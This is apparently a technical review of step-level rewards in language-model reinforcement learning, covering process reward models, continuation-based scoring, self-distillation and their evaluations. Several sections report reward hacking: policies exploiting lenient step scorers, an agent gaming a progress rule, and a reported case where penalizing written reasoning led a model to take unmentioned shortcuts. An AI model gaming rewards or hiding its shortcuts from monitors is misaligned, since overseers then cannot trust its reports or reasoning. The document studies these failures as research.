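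The algorithm fits rewards and values together, favoring the most optimistic combination that agrees with the data. Fitting the rewards first can leave the learner stuck on a worse option. In Chen and colleagues' example, the first step always earns 0.20, and the second earns 0.20 for one option and 0.19 for the other. Under a rival hypothesis, the first step earns 0 and the two options earn 0.38 and 0.39. The total for the second option is 0.39 either way. A learner that adopts the rival hypothesis always chooses that option, so it never sees the total of 0.40 that would disprove the hypothesis. The loss is only 0.01, but more attempts will never remove it. A separate reward for the first step would reveal the error immediately.

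In online training, step feedback can also direct the search. A learner trying to find a six-digit code may need up to a million guesses if it is told only whether the complete code is right. If it is told after each digit whether the code is right so far, it can find the digits one at a time in at most 60 guesses. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* proves a similar contrast for a simplified language model with $k$ possible tokens at each of $N$ positions. In the worst case, outcome rewards require a number of checks that grows as $k^N$, while exact step rewards require about $Nk$. The method with step rewards resamples each token until the text so far passes the check. In a simulation, training with step rewards also improved the model on problems where its initial chance of success was close to zero, while with outcome rewards that chance stayed near zero.

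This is compatible with the theorem for fixed data. In a fixed set of random six-digit guesses, only about one in 100,000 gets the first five digits right, so labels on every digit would still reveal little about the last one. Step feedback helps with the code mainly because the learner can use it to choose the next guess.

### A two-step problem that totals make exponentially harder

Chen and colleagues also construct a problem in which the gap is exponential even though there are only two steps. The learner has to find a hidden direction $v$, a vector of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, from a large known set. It picks a direction $a$ from the set, and the two steps then have average rewards

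$$r_1 = \tfrac13\big[1 + \langle a,v\rangle + \max(0, \langle a,v\rangle - b)\big], \qquad r_2 = \tfrac13\big[1 - \langle a,v\rangle\big].$$

The inner product $\langle a,v\rangle$ measures how close the guess is and equals 1 only if it is exactly right. The threshold $b$ is high enough that no wrong guess exceeds it. With step rewards, every guess gives some indication of how close it was, and the number of attempts needed grows roughly as $d^2$. In the total, the informative terms cancel:

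$$r_1 + r_2 = \tfrac23 + \tfrac13\max(0, \langle a,v\rangle - b).$$

With the values used in the proof, the average reward is 2/3 for any wrong direction and 7/9 for the right one. The learner can only try directions one at a time, and there can be about 600 million of them in 100 dimensions.

The upper bound above still holds, because $C_{\text{cov}}$ is at least as large as the number of directions. Step feedback does better here because the learner can use a simple pattern in the rewards that disappears when they are added. The exact cancellation is contrived, but milder losses of information are common. For example, a test suite that reports only whether every test passed doesn't show how close a failing program came to passing.

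### What a policy gradient extracts

These theorems count the attempts a learner needs if it can fit a model to all its data. Policy-gradient methods instead compute each update directly from a batch, so they may miss some of the information in the data. Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, calculate how much signal such an update carries.

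They describe a task as $n$ intermediate results, called reasoning points, that lead to a goal. Once an attempt has the prerequisites for a point, it reaches that point with probability $p$. If $K$ is the number of points an attempt reaches, the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio scales as follows.

| Reward | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 at the end if the attempt reaches every point, otherwise 0 | $p^{n/2}$ |
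| Share of points reached, as one score for the whole attempt | $1/\sqrt{n}$ |
| Separate credit for each point in the turn that reaches it | mean of $K$ divided by its standard deviation |

Both the $1/\sqrt n$ result and a guarantee that the last ratio shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$ hold only if the points don't depend too strongly on one another. With $p = 0.8$, the all-or-nothing ratio shrinks at the same rate as in the earlier $n$-step calculation.

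The exponential gap is between all-or-nothing marking and partial credit, and a single score for the share of points reached is enough to remove it. Crediting each point in its own turn gives a further, polynomial improvement. The number of attempts needed falls by a factor that grows as $n$ if every point depends on the one before, and as $n^2$ if the points are independent. Jia and colleagues also find at most a polynomial difference between reporting the same rewards separately and reporting them as a total. Their result is about the information in the data, while Fu and colleagues study what a policy gradient extracts from it.

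For a chain of points with $p = 0.8$, the mean of $K$ divided by its standard deviation is about 0.9 whether the chain has forty points or four hundred. But most of that signal concerns early points, because few attempts get further, so the policy has to learn the chain roughly in order.

Policy gradients can also waste good coverage without noise. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage as the average number of attempts needed to see an optimal response, and constructs a problem where the starting model needs at most six. Basic policy-gradient training with exact gradients steadily raises the average reward on this problem, but makes the optimal response exponentially rare before its probability recovers. A penalty for drifting from the starting model doesn't prevent this, because it has to be weak enough to let the policy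 improve.

The example requires graded rewards, because on a single pass/fail problem the average reward is the chance of success and cannot rise while successes become rarer. To address the problem in the example, Huang and colleagues repeatedly reset the penalty's reference point to the latest policy. For a simplified model that trains only a final layer, they prove that the number of attempts and updates needed then depends on the starting model's coverage.

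### Progressive point matching in practice

Fu and colleagues turn their analysis into a training method that needs one reference solution per problem. A language model extracts the reasoning points from that solution. During training, a judge counts how many of these points the attempt has reached by the end of each segment, and the segment's reward is the increase in that count. A different proof of the same lemma counts as reaching the same point, so the attempt doesn't have to copy the reference.

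Simply counting the points reached could reward an attempt that collects many intermediate results more than one that reaches the answer by another route. The method therefore counts a point as reached once the attempt has reached everything that depends on it, so a correct final answer earns full credit. Fu and colleagues prove that the best policies are then the same as under the outcome reward, provided some policy can reach the goal with probability 1. Without that condition, the two rewards can favor different policies. A policy that always reaches nine of ten points but never the goal would average 9, while one that solves the problem half the time and otherwise reaches nothing would average 5.

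They first tested the method on two tasks whose parts could each be checked exactly, a set of separate number puzzles and a chain of matrix operations. Learning was faster with point matching than with outcome rewards on both tasks, and the gap grew with the number of parts. They then trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on GSM-Infinite, a set of synthetic math problems of adjustable length, with a Gemini model as the judge. Success rates after 400 million training tokens were as follows.

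| Training reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical correctness of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points reached, one score per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points reached, credited by segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

At length 16, most of the gain came from partial credit, as the theory predicts, while at length 24 only segment-level credit helped much. On the shortest problems, segment-level credit did slightly worse than rewarding the final answer alone. Rewarding logical correctness did worse than rewarding the final answer at every length, so finer feedback doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing. Point matching also uses a reference solution that ordinary GRPO doesn't, so comparing it with outcome rewards doesn't isolate the effect of feedback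 timing.

The results on ordinary mathematics were less decisive. After training on Polaris, a set of competition-style problems, the model solved 53.5% of the 2025 AIME on a single attempt, compared with 56.0% after GRPO with outcome rewards. On HMMT, another competition, it solved 37.9%, compared with 35.4% after GRPO.

The method had a clearer advantage on problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 16 attempts with an 8,000-token limit. It outperformed both GRPO and POPE, a method that gives the policy the beginning of a reference solution. Fu and colleagues also compared training limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and the 4,000-token policy did better when both were tested at 16,000. The policy trained with 8,000 tokens learned to stop early and guess. The starting model never reached a correct answer within 4,000 tokens, so the training signal at that limit came from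 intermediate points.

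## Whether steps can be scored reliably

The calculations in favor of step-by-step feedback mostly assume a grader that makes no mistakes. Outside formal proof, a person or a model has to judge the steps, and the harder requirement is keeping those judgments accurate while the policy trains to score well on them. A grader that is right about 95% of a policy's steps today may be right about far fewer once training has moved the policy towards the kinds of steps the grader misjudges.

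### Human labels

The earliest evidence comes from people marking steps by hand. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K's grade-school math problems. Some versions learned only from whether their final answers were right, while others imitated full human solutions. Annotators marked the first major mistake in 1,560 of the model's solutions, and the team trained a process reward model (PRM) on those labels. Each system produced 96 solutions per test problem and chose one, either by majority vote or with a reward model.

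| Training | How the system chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reward for final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation of human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |

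Feedback on the process had little effect on final answers but a large effect on the reasoning behind them. For example, a model trained on final answers stated that there are "2 days in a day" but still correctly concluded that someone uses 12 face masks. The figures for wrong steps are rough, because annotators checked only 200 solutions per system and often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if a mistake counted only when two annotators agreed on it, and 31.7% if one annotator was enough.

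The outcome reward model was trained only to predict whether the final answer was right, yet its scores for individual steps agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a bad step is less likely to make the result wrong.

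They also ran a simple form of reinforcement learning, in which the model repeatedly imitated the best of its own samples. When this training started from the model that had imitated human solutions, the error rate on a single answer per problem was 35.0% with samples chosen by final answer, 34.4% with the PRM and 31.2% with the outcome reward model. The step labels gave no advantage here, although there were few of them.

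To test whether more labels would help, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to problems from the harder MATH benchmark. Labelers stopped at the first wrong step. The process reward model (PRM), a fine-tuned GPT-4, learned to predict each label and scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was right. Submitting the highest-scoring of up to 1,860 sampled solutions per problem solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recently released science and mathematics exams, with 100 samples each, the PRM chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for majority voting.

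The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so this first comparison did not isolate the effect of step labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore used the large PRM in place of human labelers and trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, some with step labels and others with a single label per solution. The models trained with step labels performed better at every dataset size. Their advantage was small when there was little step data, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues saw almost none.

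This is good evidence that step labels produce a better judge of finished solutions, but much weaker evidence about training, because Lightman and colleagues left the model that wrote the solutions unchanged. Choosing the best of 1,860 samples can make a given solution at most 1,860 times as likely to appear. Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Raising the probability of each token in a 500-token solution by 2% makes that solution about 20,000 times as likely. A strange solution that the PRM overrates may therefore never appear among the samples in a selection test, yet become the policy's usual response after training.

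### Scoring a step by finishing the attempt

A cheaper way to score steps needs only an answer key. From a given point $s$ in an attempt, the policy writes $K$ separate completions, and a program checks each final answer. The success rate estimates the value at that point:

$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k,$$

where $R_k$ is 1 if completion $k$ is correct and 0 otherwise. The difference between the estimates after and before a step then measures what the step contributed.

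Suppose a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, a large effect for one step, and we estimate the chance before and after the step from $K = 9$ completions each. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.16, and their difference has a standard error of 0.23, more than twice the true effect of 0.10. The estimated difference has the right sign only 58% of the time. It is zero 17% of the time and has the wrong sign 25% of the time. Reducing the standard error to half the effect would take about 196 completions at each of the two points.

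The number of tokens generated grows quickly with the length of the attempt. For an attempt with 20 steps of 100 tokens each, sampling nine completions from the start of every step takes about 189,000 tokens, 95 times the length of the attempt. For 100 such steps, the factor is about 450. This assumes that each completion is as long as the rest of the original attempt.

*ForkGRPO* (2026) measured the error on GSM8K with a diffusion language model, which fills in many positions of a text at once. It treated the success rate over 32 completions as the true value.

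| Completions per point | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in the value | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Changes in value with the right sign | 74.4% | 84.1% | 92.3% | 94.8% |

These figures look better than those in the worked example partly because *ForkGRPO* drew the smaller samples from the same 32 completions it used for the reference values, so the estimates and the reference values shared some errors. Many points in an easy problem also have values near 0 or 1, which can be estimated well from a few completions.

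Even a perfect estimate measures the policy's chance of reaching the correct answer from a step, not whether the step itself is right. A false statement can score well if the policy usually notices and corrects it, and a correct step can score zero if the rest of the problem is too hard. In the forty-step problem from earlier sections, an attempt with a correct first step succeeds only 0.017% of the time, so all nine completions will almost certainly fail. The method becomes informative only near the end of the solution, and few attempts get that far without a mistake. It therefore does little about the shortage of signal on the hardest problems.

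### Trained scorers and progress

Completions also provide training data for a PRM, which can then score new attempts without further sampling. Math-Shepherd, an early example, labels a step by whether sampled continuations can reach the correct answer, as *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) describes it. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) sets out the usual training objective. If a fraction $\hat q$ of the completions succeed, the PRM's prediction $r$ for that point should minimize

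$$-\hat q \log r - (1-\hat q)\log(1-r).$$

The labels are noisy because developers can generate only a few completions per step. *Improving Value-based Process Verifier via Low-Cost Variance Reduction* attributes most of the label error to this sampling noise and little to bias, and reduces the noise by combining the estimates from a step and the steps after it. A network trained on many noisy labels can average out much of the noise, but it also introduces its own errors, which recur on similar text. The labels it trains on also depend on the policy that wrote the completions, so they go out of date as the policy improves.

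A PRM of this kind predicts the chance of success after a step, so a blunder that lowers the chance from 90% to 60% scores higher than a good idea that raises it from 10% to 40%. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues that the reward should be the change in this chance. According to the theorem on advantages, this kind of step score also leaves the best policy unchanged.

*Rewarding Progress* argues that a separate policy, the prover, should write the completions. If a policy nearly always fails from both before and after a step, or nearly always succeeds from both, its results show no change, whatever the step was worth. A prover with a different level of skill may succeed from one point and fail from the other. Even a weak prover could substantially improve a stronger policy. Compared with an outcome reward model, using the resulting scorer to guide a search for solutions raised accuracy by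 more than 8% and made the search 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient.

### How value networks fail

*VinePPO* uses PPO without a trained scorer, replacing the value network's predictions with success rates over nine completions at each step. Restarting from the middle of an attempt is easy for text because the software only has to feed the partial solution back to the model.

The experiments used models with 1.1 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K and MATH. Each update took up to five times as long as an ordinary PPO update for the small model and up to twice as long for the larger one. But the small model matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the updates and a third of the time, and the larger model did so in about a third of the updates and two-thirds of the time. Increasing the number of completions per point from one to three, and then to nine, further improved the small model's accuracy.

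As the example above shows, nine completions give a poor estimate for any one step. The method still works because the errors are random and average to zero. Even a single completion per point leaves the average policy gradient correct. Each update also uses fresh completions, so the policy can't learn to exploit an error whose sign varies between updates.

*VinePPO* tested PPO's value network by sampling 256 completions at each step and treating their success rate as the true value. The share of the network's predictions within 0.05 of that value started low and gradually reached 65%, compared with 70% to 90% for estimates based on nine completions. The network often rated hopeless positions as promising, and vice versa. When picking the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. Its errors were also larger at later steps of a solution, perhaps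 because early steps closely resemble the training data while later ones vary more.

A standard diagnostic had not revealed any of this. The network explained 70% to 90% of the variance in returns, which practitioners would normally take as a sign that it was working well. But a network can achieve that by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, without learning which of two steps on the same problem is better, which is the ability credit assignment depends on.

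In the same measurements, most steps barely changed the chance of success. In one example, a single step determined the outcome, and every completion after it was correct. A single score for the whole attempt therefore gives most tokens far more credit or blame than they deserve, but scoring every step spends most of its computation on steps that hardly matter. Finding the few decisive steps first would take less computation. The solutions in these experiments were also short, and the computation spent on completions would be much harder to justify for a derivation of 20,000 tokens.

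### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

DeepSeek tried PRMs while developing R1 and gave three reasons for abandoning them. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether an intermediate step is correct is hard, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, once a learned PRM supplies the reward, the policy will exploit it, and retraining the PRM takes more computation and complicates training. DeepSeek did find PRMs useful for ranking finished responses and guiding search, but objected to using them in large-scale reinforcement learning, which Lightman and colleagues had not tested.

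The definition of a step matters least for agents, where each turn ends with an action and a visible response. For free-form reasoning, continuation scoring can avoid defining steps by cutting the text anywhere. It also provides labels without human judgment, though it has the drawbacks described above. Exploitation is the most serious of the three objections, and several cases are now well documented.

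In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) rewarded a policy with the product of a PRM's step scores instead of checking its answers. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 14.2% accuracy on a 500-problem version of MATH, compared with 39.8% after ordinary GRPO. In a separate run on problems where GRPO had found no correct answers, the PRM's scores rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed close to zero. That result alone is weak evidence, because no method solved many of those problems. Scores from a second PRM, Math-Shepherd, are better evidence. The policy's responses averaged 0.51 under the PRM it had trained against but only 0.03 under Math-Shepherd. Responses from a more cautious method averaged 0.20 and 0.14, with about the same share of correct answers. The first policy had evidently learned to produce responses that one particular PRM scored highly.

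In a geometry problem about nested circles and squares, for example, the policy that exploited the reward wrote tidy, numbered steps, described what each would do and earned a high score, but made a basic mistake and got the wrong answer. The damage also depended on the policy. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same kind of reward scored 61.0% on the MATH problems, close to its 61.7% with GRPO.

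Whether a policy can exploit a scorer depends on the direction of the scorer's errors as well as their number. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) tested this on tasks about applying access rules, where a program can determine exactly whether each step is right. Policies exploited verifiers that wrongly approved steps, whereas verifiers that wrongly rejected steps only weakened learning. The reward's overall accuracy did not predict which would happen. Every use of a wrongly approved pattern earns a reward, so a pattern that appears in 1% of steps before training might appear in most of them afterwards, while a wrongly rejected pattern becomes rarer. These results give a practical reason to prefer a strict scorer to a lenient one of equal accuracy, although no model tested had more than 4 billion parameters and the study's fitted constants did not carry over to other settings.

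### Giving the scorer less to decide

The 2026 replies mostly accept that a policy will exploit a step scorer that has enough influence. They keep the final check and limit what the scorer determines.

Agrawal and colleagues use the process reward model (PRM) only when every attempt in a group fails. If a group contains both successes and failures, credit comes only from the final check. Within an all-fail group, each step's credit is the sum of the PRM's scores for that step and all later ones, compared with the group's average. A habit that raises every sum equally therefore gains no credit, but one that raises only some of them still can. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the MATH problems rose from 39.8% to 41.6%, but it fell to 34.0% when the PRM scored every group. The 7-billion-parameter model's largest relative gain was on AIME, from 6.7% to 10%, or one more problem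 out of 30.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use the PRM only to locate the first error in a failed attempt. The first error has a definite location, and existing benchmarks test PRMs on finding it. Of 3,000 failed attempts, 88% began with at least one correct step, and on average the first 34% of the steps were correct. Their method, VPPO, gives every token of a correct attempt a reward of 1. In a failed attempt, tokens before the first error get a smaller reward $\alpha$ and the rest get 0. The method then subtracts the group's average.

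Suppose all eight attempts at a problem fail, the first third of each is correct and $\alpha$ is 0.6. The average reward per token is 0.2, so the correct beginnings get an advantage of +0.4 and everything after the first error gets −0.2. GRPO would have given every token an advantage of zero. Mistakes in successful attempts keep their full reward, so VPPO doesn't discourage a policy from making a mistake and recovering, as Moonshot worried step-level credit would.

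Liu and colleagues also tested whether correct beginnings are worth saving. On 8 of the 30 problems in the 2025 AIME, all 32 attempts failed, but at least one of the correct beginnings led to a solution when the policy continued it 32 times. This test is weaker than it looks because it allowed up to 1,024 further attempts per problem. Even if the beginnings didn't help, a policy with a constant 0.3% chance of success would fail 32 times in a row 91% of the time and then succeed at least once in 1,024 attempts 95% of the time. In training, though, VPPO beat both outcome rewards and earlier PRM methods across several mathematics benchmarks, with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. A policy could still gain reward by hiding its first error from the PRM, but a wrong answer can never receive a reward above $\alpha$ as long as the final check holds.

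*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes ProVer, a method that gives a judge even less control over rewards. The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, compares a successful agent run with failed runs at the same task and proposes a short segment that may have decided the outcome. The software then restores the states before and after that segment and has the policy finish the task eight times from each. If the success rate is higher from the later state, the segment receives the difference as extra credit. A mistake by the judge therefore wastes some computation but can't produce a reward by itself.

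The trained agents' success rates are averages over three environments: household tasks in a text simulator, shopping on a simulated website, and question answering with a search tool.

| Method | 2-billion-parameter model | 4-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| Judge's scores used directly | 54.3% | 62.3% |
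| Completions at fixed points, no judge | 50.5% | 60.6% |
| ProVer | 59.4% | 64.4% |

Because ProVer tests only one segment in some groups, the 4-billion-parameter policy generated just 2% to 17% more tokens than with GRPO. On the search task, 62.5% of the segments the judge proposed appeared to raise the success rate, compared with 19.5% of randomly chosen segments.

The check is still noisy. If a segment has no effect and the chance of success is 50% both before and after it, the estimated difference will be positive about 40% of the time, averaging 0.24 in those cases. ProVer discards negative estimates, so these false bonuses don't cancel out. It also requires at least one success in the group, so it can't help with problems the policy always fails.

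*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes a less cautious approach. Its method, DM-PRM, sends the log of an agent's actions to a commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities. For each step, the question is whether it made progress toward completing the task. Fan and colleagues didn't fine-tune this model or give it step labels, but they don't know what its developer trained it on. DM-PRM compares each probability with the group average and adds the result to the usual advantage at every step, even in groups where every attempt failed. In the first round of training, those made up 9 of 16 groups on the household tasks and 14 of 16 on the shopping tasks.

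Scoring steps with DM-PRM raised a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's success rate in household rooms not seen in training from 63.7% under GRPO to 92.9%, and its success rate on the shopping tasks from 59.1% to 72.2%. The scoring cost less than $20 per training run. The gains shrank to between 2 and 6 percentage points when Fan and colleagues added DM-PRM to GraphGPO, a method that already infers step credit by comparing attempts that pass through the same situation. GraphGPO can therefore achieve much of the large gain over GRPO without a separate scorer.

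One experiment replaced the decision model with a simple rule that rewarded any valid action that had an effect and didn't repeat an earlier one. The agent learned to look around, check its inventory and examine objects, which satisfied the rule but didn't advance the task. After 60 rounds it succeeded in 11.4% of familiar rooms, compared with 37.1% for GRPO.

The other failure came from the decision model. An untrained shopping agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases rightly scored low, while its searches scored well. Training on those scores taught the agent to search more and buy less, although no task can succeed without a purchase. Fan and colleagues fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. Reasonable scores for individual steps can therefore still create a bad incentive, and someone has to notice this in each new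 environment.

All four methods have so far been tried only on small models.

| Method | What the scorer decides | Size of trained models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriGate | Step credit in all-fail groups | 1.5 and 7 billion | Mathematics |
| VPPO | Where a failed attempt first goes wrong | 4 and 8 billion | Mathematics |
| ProVer | Which segment to test | 2 and 4 billion | Agent tasks |
| DM-PRM | Part of the credit for every step | 1.5 billion | Agent tasks |

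The runs were also short, with 100 updates for ProVer and 150 rounds for DM-PRM, compared with 10,400 updates for R1-Zero. A stronger policy trained for longer has more chances to find a scorer's mistakes, so these results only partly address DeepSeek's objection. ProVer's design seems the most likely to stay reliable, because its rewards come from the final check rather than the judge's opinion. Self-distillation avoids a separate scorer by taking its feedback from the policy's own predictions.

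### Penalizing what a model writes

Some researchers also wanted step feedback for safety. Lightman and colleagues called it "inherently safer" than outcome feedback because it rewards reasoning that people endorse, whereas a model that learns only from outcomes may find objectionable ways to achieve them. They noted that it had also improved results, so developers would not have to sacrifice performance to adopt it. Uesato and colleagues argued that it also discourages tampering, because if people judge each action on its own merits, an agent gains nothing from an action whose only benefit is to influence later ratings.

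Both arguments depend on the scorer judging what the model actually does. A written line of algebra is nearly the same thing as the work, and a wrong line usually leads to a wrong answer, but what a model writes can differ from what it intends. Uesato and colleagues themselves cautioned that written reasoning does not necessarily represent the reasoning inside the network.

Google described a case of this in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would have looked like success to anyone reading only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

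This was one accident with one kind of penalty, and it doesn't show that marking algebra mistakes makes a model hide its reasoning. It does undermine the general claim that supervising steps makes reasoning safer to trust. The reduction in reasoning errors that Uesato and colleagues found is a weak measure of safety for the same reason, since annotators could judge only what the model had written.

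The risk differs between methods. A PRM that scores the reasoning text puts direct pressure on that text. DM-PRM's scorer takes the agent's actions and their results as input, so it puts only indirect pressure on the reasoning behind them. Scoring by continuation measures only whether a step makes success more likely, regardless of how the step reads. This removes the incentive to please a reader, but it also removes the protection against tampering, because a step towards fooling the final check raises the measured chance of success just as a sound step does.

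## Whether a model can locate its own mistakes in hindsight

A program that fails its tests usually returns an error message, and many training problems come with a worked solution, but outcome-reward methods such as GRPO use only the score. Self-distillation is an attempt to turn this extra material into feedback on every token without a separate scorer. A model given the error message can often explain what went wrong, so its predictions with that message in context might show which tokens to change.

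### Re-scoring an attempt

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces SDPO, a training method built on this idea. The policy first writes an attempt $y$ at a problem $x$. The software runs the attempt and collects feedback $f$, such as the line where a program crashed and the input that made it crash. It then adds the feedback to the prompt and has the same model recompute the probability of each token in the original attempt. Papers call the model in this second role the teacher. The teacher generates no new text, so this step takes much less time than another attempt.

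The comparison of the two probabilities gives each token its own advantage. Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's advantage and SDPO's are

$$A_t^{\text{GRPO}} = r - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G), \qquad A_t^{\text{SDPO}} = \log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. SDPO gives a token a positive advantage if the feedback makes it more likely, a negative one if it makes it less likely, and zero if the feedback makes no difference.

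In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, the prompt asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model Qwen3-8B answers with `return list(range(1, n + 1))`. The feedback is "Don't include n." Python's `range` stops just before its upper limit, so the only mistake is the `+ 1`. The probabilities below are invented to show the arithmetic, with `+ 1` counted as one token. The GRPO column is calculated as if a quarter of the group succeeded.

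| Token | Probability before feedback | Probability with feedback | SDPO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | −0.25 |
| `range` | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.25 |
| `+ 1` | 0.95 | 0.05 | −2.94 | −0.25 |
| `)` in place of `+ 1` | 0.05 | 0.95 | +2.94 | none |

The last row shows a second difference. The policy didn't write the closing bracket at that point, but SDPO scores about a hundred likely tokens at every position, so the update also includes the correction. A crash produces an error message even when every attempt fails, so SDPO can learn from groups with no successful attempts.

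### SDPO's results and a re-test

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the 131 contest problems of LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark. Accuracy rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. SDPO's lead grew with model size and was slight for the smaller Qwen3 models. An older 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse with SDPO than with GRPO, presumably because a weak model makes little use of feedback in its prompt.

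Only some of the gain came from finer credit assignment. Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each attempt, so that every token in it again got the same value. The policy still did better than with GRPO, but worse than with token-level advantages. The error messages therefore helped even without indicating which parts of the text to change.

SDPO also works when the only feedback is a score, by showing the teacher a successful attempt from the same group. On science questions and tool-use tasks it averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Most of that difference came from chemistry, where one model reached 80.0% with SDPO and 57.5% with GRPO. GRPO scored higher in biology with both models. If every attempt in a group fails, this version of SDPO again has nothing to learn from.

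The programming result needs a correction because the policy trained on the same 131 problems used to evaluate it. Training used half of each problem's tests, and evaluation used all of them. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, instead trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. The table gives the changes after 200 updates, in percentage points.

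| Model | SDPO, training problems | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +18.3 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO had learned to solve its training problems rather than how to program. Even on those problems, GRPO overtook it after about 160 updates with both Qwen models; the original comparison had stopped at about 80. GRPO did improve on new problems, although it trained on the same half of the benchmark. That half has only about 65 problems, which makes memorization more likely, and SDPO might generalize better from thousands.

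The science results have a similar weakness. Adhinarta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time and tested it on the others. Training with SDPO on any of the four sciences lowered average accuracy on the other subjects by 7 to 17 points, while training with GRPO raised it by 1 or 2.

Memorization is harmless if the aim is to solve one problem. Hübotter and colleagues also ran SDPO separately on nine programming problems that Qwen3-8B almost never solves, updating the model after each batch of failures. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of cases, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling from the unchanged model. Keeping past feedback in the prompt instead of training on it did worse than both, at 35.6%. Nine problems is a small sample, but GRPO couldn't have started learning on any of them before the first success.

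### Why a change in likelihood need not be credit

The SDPO advantage measures how the feedback changes the probability of a token. Credit assignment requires something else, namely how the token changes the probability of success. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation*, connect the two with Bayes' rule. If $s_t$ is the problem plus the tokens so far, then

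$$\log\frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t, f)}{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)} = \log\frac{P(f \mid s_t, y_t)}{P(f \mid s_t)}.$$

The right-hand side measures how much easier the token makes the feedback to predict. This holds if the model's predictions with and without feedback are consistent with a single probability distribution, but training doesn't guarantee that they are.

If the feedback is simply "this attempt succeeds", the right-hand side is the logarithm of the ratio of the value after the token to the value before it, which would be proper credit. A token that raises the chance of success from 50% to 60% gets +0.18, and one that lowers it from 50% to 10% gets −1.61.

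When the feedback is a worked solution, a token earns credit for making the text of that solution more predictable. If the solution uses induction, an attempt that announces induction and then does it wrong can gain credit for the announcement, while a correct proof that uses another method can lose credit. Shen and colleagues also found that stock phrases such as "To solve this problem efficiently" earned about as much credit as the choice of algorithm. Their correction reduces the credit for tokens that the teacher would also find likely given an unrelated problem.

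### The Salesforce tests

In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested at Salesforce whether the score tracks success in practice. They used gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on the 2025 AIME. Another language model read each attempt and wrote one helpful explanation and one plausible but wrong one. Each token's score was its log-probability given the helpful explanation minus its log-probability given the wrong one.

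Nguyen and colleagues then averaged the scores over each attempt and measured the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC was 0.505, and guessing gives 0.5. A separate judge with the same material picked the better solution about 94% of the time, so the information needed to do better was available, but the token probabilities didn't reflect it.

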